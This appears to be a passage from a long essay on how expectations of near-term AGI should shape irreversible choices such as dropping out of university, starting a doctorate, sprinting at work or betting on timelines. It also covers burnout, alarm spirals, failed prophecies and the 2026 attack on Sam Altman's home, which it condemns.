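It isn't clear how much the attack damaged the movement. Transformer found that many people outside the AI world responded with jokes and even approval, and public concern about AI kept rising. But opponents are looking for ways to discredit people who worry about AI. thezvi describes personal attacks in October on anyone associated with AI safety, mainly effective altruists.

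Katja Grace thinks too much regulation would do tiny harm compared with too little, which is a good answer to one worry about haste. If she is right, campaigners for a pause needn't be very afraid of getting more than they ask for. Her argument doesn't cover the risk that a failed campaign makes the next one harder, or that a job brings AGI forward. So someone in a hurry has less to fear from writing to a legislator this week than from taking the first job they can get at an AI company.

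## Choices that cannot be undone: leaving study, work and long plans

If AGI turns out to be thirty years away, someone who left university or a secure job because of a forecast may have lost far more than someone who spent an evening writing to a legislator. The person who left loses both what they gave up before noticing the mistake and what it takes to get back to where they were. A student who spends the summer at an AI safety organisation and returns in the autumn loses a summer at most, but one who gives up the degree may have to apply again, pay again and repeat courses.

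A choice that is easy to reverse has option value, because the person can act on today's forecast and still make use of next year's. It should take a higher probability that the forecast is right to justify a choice that is hard to reverse, since a mistake would be difficult to correct. The common choices below start with those that are usually easiest to reverse.

| Choice | What it takes to go back |
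|---|---|
| Changing projects | A few weeks of catching up |
| Taking a leave of absence | A later graduation, without the friends who have already left |
| Moving to another city | A second move, and perhaps another change of school for the children |
| Quitting a secure job | Months of searching, perhaps for lower pay |
| Abandoning a degree | A new application, more fees and perhaps repeated courses |
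| Taking on debt | Repayment with interest, even if the money is gone |

How easily a choice can be undone varies from person to person. A nurse who resigns may find a similar job within weeks, while a professor who gives up a permanent post may never get another.

A step can also become harder to reverse after someone has taken it. Hindustan Times' *Forget Wall Street. Elite Students Are Spending Their Summers on Startup Dreams* describes Leïa Ryan, who took a leave of absence after her second year at Yale to run a start-up that builds knowledge systems for biology labs. Formally, she can go back, but her company has raised $600,000, and she thinks it would be irresponsible to be in school after making a promise to investors. She expects her leave to be permanent.

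### When waiting is the irreversible choice

Staying can be as hard to reverse as leaving. Stanford Magazine's *Pressing Pause* (2026) profiles Jessica Fry and five other students who left Stanford and later graduated. Near the end of Fry's second year, her agent called about a part on Broadway and asked whether she could be in New York by Tuesday. Leaving was the easier choice to reverse, because Stanford would keep a place for her and she couldn't take the part later. She performed for about two years, came back, and is now a doctoral student in physics at MIT.

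A student who gets an offer from an AI safety organisation can likewise ask whether the job and the university place will both still be available in a year. If both will, there is less hurry. If only the university place will, there is already a good case for taking the job, and short timelines strengthen it. But if timelines are in fact short, the job may be worth much less next year, even if the organisation is willing to wait.

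Some deadlines are more flexible than they seem. An employer who wants an answer by Friday may accept one in a month, and asking carries little risk.

### Students who have left

Two of the summer-programme students in Hindustan Times' article, Ryan and Charles Muehlberger of Princeton, were taking time off. Muehlberger took a gap year to build a start-up that runs open-source AI models on people's own devices. Four weeks in, he was in Barcelona pitching to customers. Financial Express' *‘Law and Med school are no longer safe’* reports a third case, described by Henry Hoffmann, head of computer science at the University of Chicago. A student in his department with no professional experience dropped out for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the Chinese technology company.

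Chan (2026), in *Three students reflect on decisions to leave Stanford*, adds a fourth case, David Pantera, who had left Stanford's business school but already had a Stanford degree from 2021. The other two students, Keven Pi and John Tian, were still weighing their plans.

Four departures are too few to show how common leaving is, and it is too early to know how the recent ones will turn out. At least three of the four students left for a start-up or a well-paid job, which is a different reason from expecting AGI to make the degree worthless or wanting to prevent a catastrophe. A student who leaves for a good business opportunity might do the same even if their median forecast for AGI were 2050.

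Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, advises promising students to join AI labs before they finish their degrees, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*. He thinks people hired before graduating have done exceptionally well. But labs probably make early offers only to students who already look exceptional, and Brown's sample doesn't include students who left without an offer. OpenAI also benefits if talented people join sooner. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, who spent two years at university, thinks four years is too long, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says four years is too long for college*.

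Even some investors and founders advise students to stay at university. Ann Miura-Ko, a partner at the venture capital firm Floodgate, told students at one of the summer programmes to stay because it is hard to know which ideas will become billion-dollar companies. In *Don't drop out because an adult wants you to*, Gupta (2026), the co-founder of an AI company and a master's student at Stanford, worries about students who leave because investors have made staying feel like falling behind, sometimes by offering them money before they have an idea for a company. He does not object to students leaving because a project has become the centre of their lives.

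Gupta also points out that students get only one first year at university. A leave of absence protects a student's degree better than the rest of student life. When Nick Thach returned to Stanford after a year off testing roller coasters, most of his friends had graduated and he had to start from scratch, though the break had made him appreciate his studies more.

### What students expect

Many more students worry about AI than change their field of study because of it. The Los Angeles Times article *College students are in search of 'AI-proof' majors* (2026) cites a 2025 Harvard poll in which about 70% of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI*, from the Economic Innovation Group, cites a study in which 16% of students said they had already changed their field of study because of AI. The students weren't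 asked whether they were moving away from AI or towards it.

Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026), in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, found a calmer mood at Dartmouth College, where 84% of respondents thought AI was changing jobs in the field they hoped to enter rather than eliminating them. Dartmouth is highly selective, so its students may have better prospects than most. The results are also compatible, because AI can make it harder to get a first job even in a field that survives. None of these figures is about AGI, so they don't show how many students expect it before they graduate.

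Changing subjects is a much smaller step than leaving university. Josephine Timperman, a student at Miami University in Ohio, switched her major from business analytics to marketing because AI could easily automate the basic skills she was learning. She kept analytics as a minor and plans to take a one-year master's course in it, so it would still be easy for her to change her mind.

*How do I plan my life*, a forum post, is by a computer science student who was due to graduate in 2028 and was thinking of dropping out or at least switching majors. The student had seen a prediction market put the chance of AGI arriving before graduation at 48%. But one of the student's other worries was that computer science graduates would face fierce competition even without AGI. That is a reason to switch majors, but it doesn't show that the student would do better without a degree.

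### How often students come back

More than 8,000 Stanford students have taken time out and later graduated. On average they took 6.5 years from entry to degree, about two and a half years longer than a four-year course. These figures cover only people who finished, so they don't show what share of students who leave come back. The return rate would be about 80% if another 2,000 students had left and never returned, and about 50% if another 8,000 had, but the 6.5-year average would be the same in both cases.

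Stanford Magazine also describes Stanford as unusually easy to come back to, but circumstances can still make returning difficult. Thomas Isakovich left to run a data storage company, and his father told him he would have to pay his own way if he returned. The company raised $27 million but failed after the dot-com crash. He went back and graduated in 2006, after seven years away. Summer Sanders, an Olympic swimmer, was only seven units short of her degree when her television career took off, and she took another 23 years to finish. Before leaving, a student should find out how long the university will hold the place, whether financial aid will still be available and whether old credits expire.

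### Leaving, staying or taking a year off

Suppose a student can leave university permanently to work on AI safety, stay, or take a year's leave. Leaving permanently does 8 units of good in the early world and none in the other two. Staying does none in the early world and 20 in the others. A year's leave does 8 in the early world and 17 instead of 20 in the others, because it delays the degree and the student might not come back.

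| Choice | Early world (30%) | Middle and late worlds (70%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave for good | 8 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Stay | 0 | 20 | 14 |
| Take a year's leave | 8 | 17 | 14.3 |

A year's leave is slightly better than staying, and both are far better than leaving for good. Leaving for good beats staying only if the chance of the early world is over 71%, whereas a year's leave beats staying if it is over 27%. (The earlier thresholds for interrupting and abandoning a degree came from different invented numbers.)

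The student may be wrong about what the work or the degree is worth. In the table below, as above, a year's leave always reduces the degree's value by 15%.

| What changes | Leave for good | Stay | Year's leave | Chance of the early world above which leaving for good beats staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 | 14 | 14.3 | 71% |
| The work is worth 4 | 1.2 | 14 | 13.1 | 83% |
| The work is worth 16 | 4.8 | 14 | 16.7 | 56% |
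| The degree is worth 10 | 2.4 | 7 | 8.4 | 56% |
| The degree is worth 5 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 38% |

If the work is worth only 4, the student should stay. This matters for anyone who would leave without a job, since they may spend much of the year looking for one. Even if the degree is worth only 5, leaving for good is the worst option when the chance of the early world is 30%.

The assumption that leaving for good has no value in the later worlds may be unfair, because someone who leaves for a real job gains experience. If that experience were worth 10 in those worlds, leaving for good would have an expected value of 9.4, and it would be better than staying if the chance of the early world were above 56%.

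A year's leave beats staying by only 0.3, which is too small a margin to rely on. That margin depends on a year's leave doing as much good in the early world as leaving permanently, which is reasonable if most of the good comes in the first year or the student can extend the leave when AGI looks close. If the student has to go back after a year and does only a third as much good, the expected value of the leave falls to 12.7, and staying is better.

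The result also depends on how likely the student is to come back, which is why the missing return rate matters so much. Suppose the delay itself lowers the degree's value by 1 unit, to 19, for a student who returns, and that a student who never returns gets nothing. The table's 17 then implies about a 10% chance of never returning. If that chance is above about 13%, the student should stay. The chance might be well below 13% for a student with a guaranteed place and family support, but perhaps not for one who is already struggling with fees.

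These numbers also limit option value. If the student could find out today which world they were in, they would leave in the early world and stay in the others, for an expected value of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 20, or 16.4. Without that knowledge, the best choice is worth 14 if a leave of absence isn't available. Perfect information would therefore be worth 2.4, and keeping a choice open while waiting for imperfect information can't be worth more than that.

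### Starting a doctorate

A doctorate usually comes after a first degree and takes longer, so short timelines are a stronger reason against starting one. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time within each period of the illustrative split, there is a 40% chance that it arrives before someone starting a six-year doctorate now would finish.

Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative AI team, thinks AI research will be "gone by the time you finish a PhD". He is also doubtful about medicine and law, because their degrees take so long that students could waste years on them. Tarifi earned his own AI doctorate in 2012, when doing so was much less risky. Financial Express counters that people with AI doctorates are still in demand, since nearly 70% took private-sector jobs in 2023, compared with about 20% two decades earlier. But those graduates started their doctorates years before,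 so their success is weak evidence of what a doctorate started in 2027 will be worth in 2033.

The newly qualified Indian doctor in *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* was unwilling to start training that takes more than ten years. Under the illustrative split, the chance that AGI arrives within that time is 53%. He still wanted to specialise, because he thought doctors in India had far fewer opportunities without a postgraduate qualification, but he wanted a shorter route.

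Another participant in that discussion said they might have reorganised their life around AI safety if the acceleration in AI had come a year or two earlier, when they had no other responsibilities. By the time it came, they had committed themselves to a long task that took all their effort. They carried on with it, and thought it had given them insights that might help with AI safety. People in this position have an obvious motive to believe that, but they may be right.

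The best argument for starting a doctorate is that the student doesn't have to commit to all six years. Many American programmes pay a stipend and let students leave with a master's degree after about two years. There is a 20% chance that AGI comes within those two years. A student could also choose a first project that produces useful results within a year, and decide at the two-year mark whether to continue. This plan works less well in fields where the first years are all preparation, or in countries where a student who leaves early gets nothing.

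A person can reasonably finish their own doctorate while advising a friend against starting one. Somebody with one year left has a 90% chance of getting the degree before AGI, and needs only one more year of work to get its full benefit. The five years they have already spent are gone either way, so they should compare only the remaining year with what they could do instead.

### Trials, review dates and triggers

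People can make these choices less risky without knowing when AGI will arrive. A small trial is often the best first step. TekTrek, a summer incubator that recruits mainly from MIT, Harvard and Princeton, encourages its students to take what they have gained back to campus in the autumn. A student interested in AI safety could spend a summer on a research project before asking for a year's leave. They would learn whether they are good at the work and whether anyone will pay them to do it; without that evidence, the 8 in the table is a guess.

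Fixed review dates help when forecasts keep changing. Clara, the student who dropped out twice, reconsidered her degree whenever Jurkovic changed his median forecast. She could instead have reconsidered it once a year, a month before the deadline for requesting leave, when she would have had to decide anyway. In between, she could have read the news without having to decide anything.

Some news should change a plan before its next review date, so it helps to decide in advance which events would count. One participant in a discussion of how timelines affect their lives suggested doing nothing particularly weird while the range of possible dates is wide, but watching for strong signs that AI is five to ten years away and then changing how they save. When asked for an example of such a sign, they admitted they didn't have a good one. A rule like this is hard to follow because almost any impressive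 new model could count as the sign, or none could.

A better trigger is something the person can check, together with what they will do about it. A student of software engineering might write:

- If entry-level hiring in my field falls for two quarters in a row, I will apply for jobs now and ask about a leave of absence.
- If AI agents regularly finish week-long professional tasks with little supervision in several fields, outside demonstrations, I will bring my next review forward to this month.
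- If AI makes no progress on real work for a year at several companies, I will go back to the plan I would have had without AI.

The third item matters because people who list only alarming events can only move towards leaving. It also gives someone on leave a reason to return.

No single event is a reliable signal to act. In the scenario published with Jurkovic's 2024 advice, the US government imposes extreme oversight on the AI companies in late 2026. A student who had made that their only trigger would still be waiting, although Jurkovic's median for AGI is once again the end of 2027. Outsiders also get some news late, as METR's findings about Anthropic's unreleased models showed. So it makes sense to act when two or three signs appear together, and to choose early signs for actions that take months to arrange.

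A trigger can be worth about as much as leaving at once. Suppose a warning appears within a year in half of all early worlds, and as a false alarm in a tenth of the others. The student stays until it appears and then takes a year's leave, which does 5 units of good in the early world instead of 8 because of the late start. The expected value is:

0.3 × 0.5 × 5 + 0.7 × (0.1 × 17 + 0.9 × 20) = 14.5

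That is slightly more than the 14.3 for taking leave now. The student misses half of the early worlds, but usually avoids interrupting a degree that turns out to be useful. If the warning appeared in only a fifth of early worlds, the plan would be worth 14.1, and leaving now would be slightly better.

### Bets and loans on timelines

People who disagree about timelines could also bet on them. A reader of Jurkovic's 2024 advice proposed a bet with a mid-2029 deadline, to match Jurkovic's median for superintelligence at the time. Jurkovic had put his median that late largely because treaties, pauses, sabotage or war might slow things down. He declined the bet for the time being because it wasn't clear that he would be alive after superintelligence, that money would still be worth anything or that anyone would uphold the agreement.

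The reader then proposed different terms, under which Jurkovic would receive $10,000, adjusted for inflation, if Metaculus resolved its question on superintelligence with a date by the end of 2029. Otherwise, Jurkovic would pay the reader the same amount. An ambiguous result would cancel the bet. By Jurkovic's own forecast, the later deadline made him slightly more likely to win than lose. The reader was also willing to move the deadline again to allow for the risk that Jurkovic would win but neither of them would be alive to settle the bet.

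Better odds could also make up for that risk. Let p be the probability that the believer in short timelines gives to winning, and m how useful each dollar of winnings would be to them compared with a dollar they lose, allowing for the chance that they never receive it. For each dollar they stake, they need to win at least:

(1 − p) ÷ (p × m)

If p is 50% and m is one quarter, the believer needs $4 for every dollar staked. A sceptic who puts the chance at 10% would pay up to $9, so the two can agree on terms. A sceptic who puts it at 30% would pay only about $2.30, so there is no bet that both would take, even though their estimates differ by 20 percentage points.

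The sceptic could instead pay the believer first and be repaid, with something extra, only if AGI hasn't arrived by the deadline. Ignoring ordinary interest, a believer who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then should be willing to repay up to $2 for each dollar received, and a sceptic who gives it a 10% chance should accept anything over about $1.11. The believer can use the money before AGI, which solves the main problem Jurkovic raised. But the sceptic has to trust the believer to repay years later, and a believer who has quit their job and spent the money may be unable to.

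A bank loan, unlike money from a sceptic, must still be repaid if AGI arrives early. This is a drawback of some people's suggestion that believers in short timelines borrow from a bank instead.

A bet that pays out if AGI comes early is also a bad hedge for a student who has left university because of AI. They will need money most if AGI comes late and they have no degree, but in that case they would lose the bet. To protect themselves, they would have to bet against their own forecast or set aside the $10,000 to pay for going back.

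## What sustained urgency does to health and judgment

In the worked examples, the graduate, the student and the campaigner work at full strength for as long as their plans last. Real people get tired and sometimes ill, and frightened people make choices they later regret. Someone who expects AGI within a year or two may feel they should work every weekend until then, but they might not get more done that way.

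The usual word for the risk is burnout, which the World Health Organization (WHO) defines as the result of chronic workplace stress that a person hasn't managed to bring under control. Its three parts are exhaustion, growing distance from the job or cynicism about it, and a feeling of getting little done. The definition covers only work, so an insurance clerk who likes the job but lies awake worrying about AI doesn't have burnout, though they may need help just as much. A safety researcher can have both problems, because they work all day on the thing they fear.

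### Long hours in an earlier emergency

Most of the evidence on overwork comes from people in other jobs, and some of the most useful was collected during an emergency, the First World War. When war broke out in 1914, the British government suspended its limits on working hours in factories that made war supplies, and weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common for men. The army badly needed shells, and managers assumed that longer hours would produce more of them. In 1915 the government set up a committee to study these workers' health, and its investigators recorded how long people worked and how much they produced.

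Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, reanalysed those records. His main data are 122 weekly observations on four groups in one large factory, about 210 workers in all. The groups' average weeks ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours. Up to about 49 hours, output rose in proportion to the time worked. After that each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. A 70-hour week produced roughly as much as a 56-hour one.

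Rest days mattered too. For the same number of hours, a week that included Sunday work produced about 10% less than one that didn't. Pencavel estimates that 70 hours spread over seven days produced slightly less than 48 hours over six.

These figures may understate the harm, because they leave out workers who were too ill to come in, and patriotism may have kept tired people going. But the sample is small, and the work was physical, with output that was easier to count than a policy researcher's ideas. A desk worker might tire more slowly, though a tired programmer can also introduce an error that takes longer to fix than the extra hour saved. A follow-up paper, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016), looks at neighbouring weeks and argues that a long week can also lower output in later weeks if it leaves too little time to recover.

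The urgency of the war didn't change how many hours a person could usefully work. In January 1916 the committee recommended shorter hours because it thought they would not reduce output. Two years later it decided that its own limits were still too high.

Long hours are also linked to serious illness. PAHO's *Long working hours increasing deaths from heart disease and stroke* (2021) reports a WHO and International Labour Organization estimate that 745,000 people died in 2016 from strokes and heart disease as a result of working at least 55 hours a week. The estimate draws on 37 studies of heart disease and 22 of stroke, with more than 1.6 million participants in total, according to Safety+Health's *Long working hours kill 745,000 people a year, WHO and ILO estimate*. Complex reported that people who worked 55 or more hours had a 35% higher risk of stroke and a 17% higher risk of dying from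 heart disease than those who worked 35 to 40. People who work such long hours may also differ from others in income, sleep or kind of job, and these differences are hard to adjust for fully.

A small risk is still small after a 35% increase. If a healthy thirty-year-old had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a stroke each year, three years of long hours would add about one in a thousand to their total risk. For someone confident that AGI is close, this is a fairly weak reason to go home early. The lost output in the munitions data is a better reason, because it shows up in the same week.

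### When a sprint is worth it

Short bursts of extra work can still make sense. Suppose steady work produces 1 unit of output a month and sprinting produces 1.2, but each month of sprinting carries a 4% chance of a breakdown that stops all output for up to six months.

Sprinting this month gains 0.2 units. If n months remain afterwards (n no more than six) and the person would sprint through those too, a breakdown would lose them up to 1.2 × n units. With a 0.04 chance of breakdown, the expected loss is about 0.04 × 1.2 × n, which is more than 0.2 once n passes 4.2. So with a known end date, a month's sprint is worth it only if about four months or fewer will follow.

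| Months until a known end | Steady work throughout | Sprint throughout | Sprint in the last five months only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 12.0 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| 60 | 60.0 | 58.7 | 60.5 |

Sprinting the whole time does slightly better than steady work over one year, because someone who breaks down near the end has little work left to lose, but it does worse over five years. Saving the sprint for the end is at least as good in every row, but that requires knowing when the end is.

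Nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Suppose it has the same chance of arriving in any month. Always sprinting and never sprinting then produce equal amounts of work when that chance is about 5% a month, or 46% within a year. The illustrative split, with its 30% chance of AGI within three years, implies about 1% a month, so steady work is better. Jurkovic's latest median, the end of 2027, implies almost exactly 5%. On these invented numbers, even someone who plans by one of the shortest forecasts would get no more done by always sprinting than by never sprinting.

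The 20% is probably too high as well. If each extra hour beyond 49 a week adds less than the one before, working 20% longer adds less than 20% to output. If the sprint adds only 10%, the chance of the end coming would have to reach about 25% a month for constant sprinting to be worthwhile.

Jurkovic reached a similar view in 2024 without doing the calculation. He told readers not to neglect their health, because people would need to be in good shape when AI was changing fastest, and he thought a sustainable routine looked much the same on a three-year timeline as on a ten-year one. That fits the example, since losing six months means losing the same amount of work on either timeline, unless the loss comes close to the end. If anything, the loss is worse on the three-year timeline because it takes up a larger share of the time. He also suggested thinking through possible futures beforehand,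 partly so that events would be less of a shock.

Working at a sprint makes sense when the end date is fixed. A campaigner whose bill goes to a committee vote in six weeks can reasonably give up weekends until then. AGI has no fixed date, so it would be a mistake to treat the whole period before it the same way.

### Alarm that feeds itself

People can also live in a permanent emergency without working any longer than usual. In late 2022, a writer who had gone through this in AI risk circles in 2015 and 2016, and ended up severely depressed, published an explanation of how it happens:

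1. A person carries some painful feeling, which may have nothing to do with AI.
2. Thinking about the end of the world gives the feeling an outside cause, and thinking hard about strategy distracts from it.
3. The relief doesn't last, because the feeling is still there, so the person goes back to the thoughts.
4. This turns into a habit, much like drinking, and alarmed people pass it on by alarming each other.

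The writer offered a test based on the body's emergency response, the pounding heart and quick breath that evolved for dangers a person has minutes to escape. If this response starts over something no action in the next few minutes could affect, the person has misjudged their present surroundings, even if they are right about the future. The writer suggested noticing each time the thoughts returned, pausing, paying attention to the body for a few breaths and then carrying on. The writer accepted that the danger from AI might be real, but thought people in this state couldn't see it clearly and would make it worse by trying to help.

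Some readers recognised themselves. One had spiralled in 2018 and felt they had got out by luck. Another had used worrying about AI strategy as an escape for years, and thought stopping had been a key step towards doing useful work. Another reader pointed to an earlier essay, whose author had talked with hundreds of people as they came to take superintelligence seriously. Some agonised over whether they could still buy a cup of cocoa, or sat on a beach because rest was on their to-do list.

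Others said it wasn't true of them, because they felt no thrill or panic and still thought AI would probably kill everyone. Several also disliked that disagreement counted as a symptom in this argument. The same reasoning could dismiss anything a person cares about, including a baseball team.

One reader challenged the test with a puzzle. A person will die of thirst in a few days unless they open a door with a five-digit code, and trying every combination takes up to 28 hours. Nothing they do in the next minute is likely to save them, but they are in mortal danger and should get started. Somebody replied that panic still wouldn't help with the lock. Both points seem right, which leaves a more modest version of the claim, that a racing heart is a poor guide to what to do about a slow danger, whether or not the danger is real.

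The claim that frightened people should calm down before they try to help is the boldest part of the argument and has the least support. One critic pointed out that people who were still struggling with their fears have probably done most of the important work in history. Working on one's feelings can also go on indefinitely and become a way of avoiding the problem. Another reader suggested giving the same research problem to an alarmed group and a calm group to see which made more progress. Without such an experiment, the only evidence is people's accounts of themselves.

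One such account is by a person who posts as Sam and grew steadily more anxious about extinction over about a year from March 2023. Sam is no longer anxious about the end of the world, only about ordinary things such as talking to people and preparing presentations. Sam describes being anxious when taking action and depressed when not. But Sam tells anyone in an acute crisis to put getting well first, since others will continue the work in the meantime. The sprint example supports this advice, because a breakdown can lose six units and a month off loses only one.

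AI may not be the main cause of some people's distress. One reader knew two people whose fear about the environment seemed to hide an anxiety disorder, because a threat to the whole planet seemed enough to explain why they felt terrible. Someone who can't sleep or work for weeks should see a doctor, even if their forecast is correct.

### Deciding in a hurry

In laboratory experiments, people who have little time to choose tend to look at less of the information and fall back on simpler rules. This isn't always a mistake, since a simple rule can do nearly as well as a careful comparison when time is short. But the experiments usually involve seconds or minutes, and a person who expects AGI in a year isn't under that kind of pressure unless they impose it on themselves.

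A week is about 2% of a year. Suppose someone with a year left is choosing a job, and there is a 20% chance that they pick one where they achieve nothing. If spending a week talking to people who know the field cuts that chance to 15%, their expected output rises from 80% of a year's work to about 83%, even after losing the week. When the end might be ten years away, the week is only about 0.2% of the time left. Few if any realistic timelines are so short that a person should resign on the day they read an alarming report.

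Fear also affects which options people notice. thezvi quotes Kokotajlo as saying, after METR's report on Anthropic, "I am scared, sad, and angry." This is understandable from someone who thinks an intelligence explosion will probably begin next year, and Kokotajlo published a long analysis alongside it. A reader who takes in only the feeling may rush towards whichever option looks most drastic, which is often the hardest to undo.

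### One report and many forecasters

Psychologists have often found that when people who lean the same way discuss a question, they end up leaning further that way, an effect called group polarisation. Members hear mostly arguments for their own side, and they may want the others' approval. One reader of the 2022 explanation described a version of this among friends, who seemed to compete to be the most worried each time a new AI model came out, as if greater alarm showed greater intelligence.

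Groups can also count the same evidence several times. In November 2026, when forecasters moved their dates earlier, the AI Futures Project said METR's report was the largest influence on its new dates, and thezvi describes many others reacting to the same report.

Suppose a reader starts with a 30% chance that AI will take over AI research in 2027, and thinks METR's findings are twice as likely if that will happen as if it won't. The findings raise the odds from 3:7 to 6:7, or 46%. The reader then hears that three forecasters have changed their minds. Treating each change as new evidence of the same strength doubles the odds three more times, to 48:7, or 87%. But if all three forecasters were reacting to METR's report, most of that increase comes from counting one report four times. They may have read it more carefully than the reader did, so their views add some evidence, but much less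 than three more investigations would.

Sceptics who quote one another make the same mistake in the other direction. In either group, it helps to write down an estimate before hearing anyone else's, and to ask people what changed their minds as well as what they now believe.

### What happens when a date passes

Critics sometimes compare people with short timelines to religious groups that predict the end of the world. The best-known American example is the Millerites, followers of the preacher William Miller, who expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844 after an earlier date had passed. When nothing happened, many left the movement. Some of those who stayed reinterpreted the prophecy, and one group grew into the Seventh-day Adventist Church.

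For decades, most educated people got their idea of how believers react when a prediction fails from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed aliens were sending her messages. Martin told her followers that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue them first. According to the book, when neither came, the group decided its own goodness had saved the world and began seeking converts more eagerly than before. The case became a classic illustration of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

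*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly opened archives to argue that this is largely false. Martin's followers had been trying to win converts well before the date, including through two press releases. After the date passed, Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. The researchers had also interfered. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority, and one of the paid observers pretended to receive psychic messages. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* points out that the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the membership.

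Later studies of other groups mostly did not find the same effect. A Pentecostal group whose predicted apocalypse didn't happen did not start looking for converts, and a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. Kelly also thinks researchers have overestimated how often such movements survive, because surviving groups are much easier to study than those that have disappeared. The Adventists illustrate this, since far fewer people would have heard of Miller if all his followers had gone home.

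Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, disputes part of this. He told The Debrief that the leaders' belief in UFOs deepened after the flood failed to come, and that a flawed study doesn't refute the theory of cognitive dissonance. Martin went on to a long career as a spiritual medium. So people may give up a particular date but keep the beliefs behind it.

The comparison with AI forecasters fails in several ways. Martin was certain of a single date, and her evidence was messages that only she received. The forecasters give probabilities over many years, publish their reasoning, and have moved their dates both later and earlier as evidence came in. Outsiders can check at least some of the evidence, and many people who don't believe in prophecy share some of the forecasters' concern.

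Giving probabilities also has a drawback, because a forecaster who never commits to a date is hard to prove wrong. Keeping score over time helps fix this. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI within the coming year, five years in a row. If the forecasts were right, the chance of all five years passing without AGI would be about 8%. One year without AGI is weak evidence against the forecasts, but after five the forecaster should change their method.

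The comparison fits people's life choices better. Charles Laughead, one of Martin's closest followers, lost his job as a doctor at a university health centre shortly before the predicted flood because he had tried to convert student patients. Someone who has given up a career because of a predicted date can find it painful to admit that the date was wrong, whatever the prediction was based on. If Kelly is right, though, most people do eventually admit it. A campaign built around one year may then have the opposite problem to the one described in *When Prophecy Fails*, because its supporters leave when the year ends even though the danger may only be delayed.

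### Violence

Prosecutors connect the 10 April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home to beliefs about AI. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), a 20-year-old man travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill Altman, threw a Molotov cocktail at his home and then tried to set fire to his AI company's premises. Nobody was hurt. The federal charges concern explosives and an unregistered firearm, and Fortune (2026) reports that the California charges include two counts of attempted murder.

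According to the criminal complaint, police found a document on the man about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". No court had tried these allegations when ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) covered a hearing on 8 July, where the judge set a date for the preliminary hearing and new details emerged about the man's mental health. Two days after the attack, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at the same house. Police arrested two people, but Thubron gives no motive in *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity*, so there is no good reason to count that incident as being about AI.

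One case can't show that believing in short timelines makes people violent. FOX LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that it is unclear what led the man from online discussion to an attack. Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that 52% of Americans worry about AI. Hardly any of them have attacked anyone. Still, a person who is isolated, certain and convinced that almost no time is left has lost several of the usual restraints against doing something terrible.

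Groups that campaign for urgent action condemned the attack immediately. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI", according to Newsmax's *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home* (2026). PauseAI, whose online forum the man had joined about two years earlier, said he had never had a role in the group. Its moderators had flagged one of his messages as ambiguous, but none of his messages openly called for violence.

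The first reason to reject violence is that trying to kill people is wrong, and a forecast doesn't change that. Violence would also defeat the campaigners' own purpose, because they want laws, international agreements and companies that pause together, which all depend on persuading voters, officials and the companies' staff. An AI company can replace its chief executive, and the attack gives its staff a reason to see critics as a threat. Altman wrote afterwards that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and asked people to de-escalate their rhetoric and tactics.

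Telling people how dangerous AI might be doesn't amount to encouraging violence. Christiano can say that the risk of a takeover is exceptionally high and ask for a slowdown in the same lecture. But people who speak publicly about extinction will sometimes reach listeners who are already desperate. Speakers can give a probability instead of a certainty, name something lawful that a listener could do this week, and take it seriously when someone in their group starts to talk about hurting people.

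### When calm is the mistake

A person who feels calm about AI can be just as wrong as one who panics. At the end of February 2020, China had locked down cities, Italy had started to follow, and some people in the US were already buying up masks. Many others calmly carried on as usual, largely because everyone around them was doing the same, so their calm was not evidence about how dangerous the virus was.

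Something similar may have happened with AI. thezvi thinks many of the people who shortened their timelines in November should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving internally. On this view, they were alarmed partly because they adjusted late, when adjusting gradually would have left them less to take in at once.

One reader of the 2022 explanation, unlike most, worried that their lack of panic might mean they didn't really believe in the danger. They pictured the disaster to see what they would feel, and felt a quiet sadness. That seems a reasonable way to feel about something terrible that may happen and that nobody can stop right away. But someone could feel the same sadness and still ignore the subject, so the feeling alone doesn't show whether a person takes the danger seriously.

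Written triggers, like those of the software engineering student, give some protection against both complacency and fear, because the student chose them before knowing how the news would feel. A calm student will be tempted to explain away a fall in entry-level hiring, while a frightened one will find reasons to disregard a year in which AI made no progress on real work.
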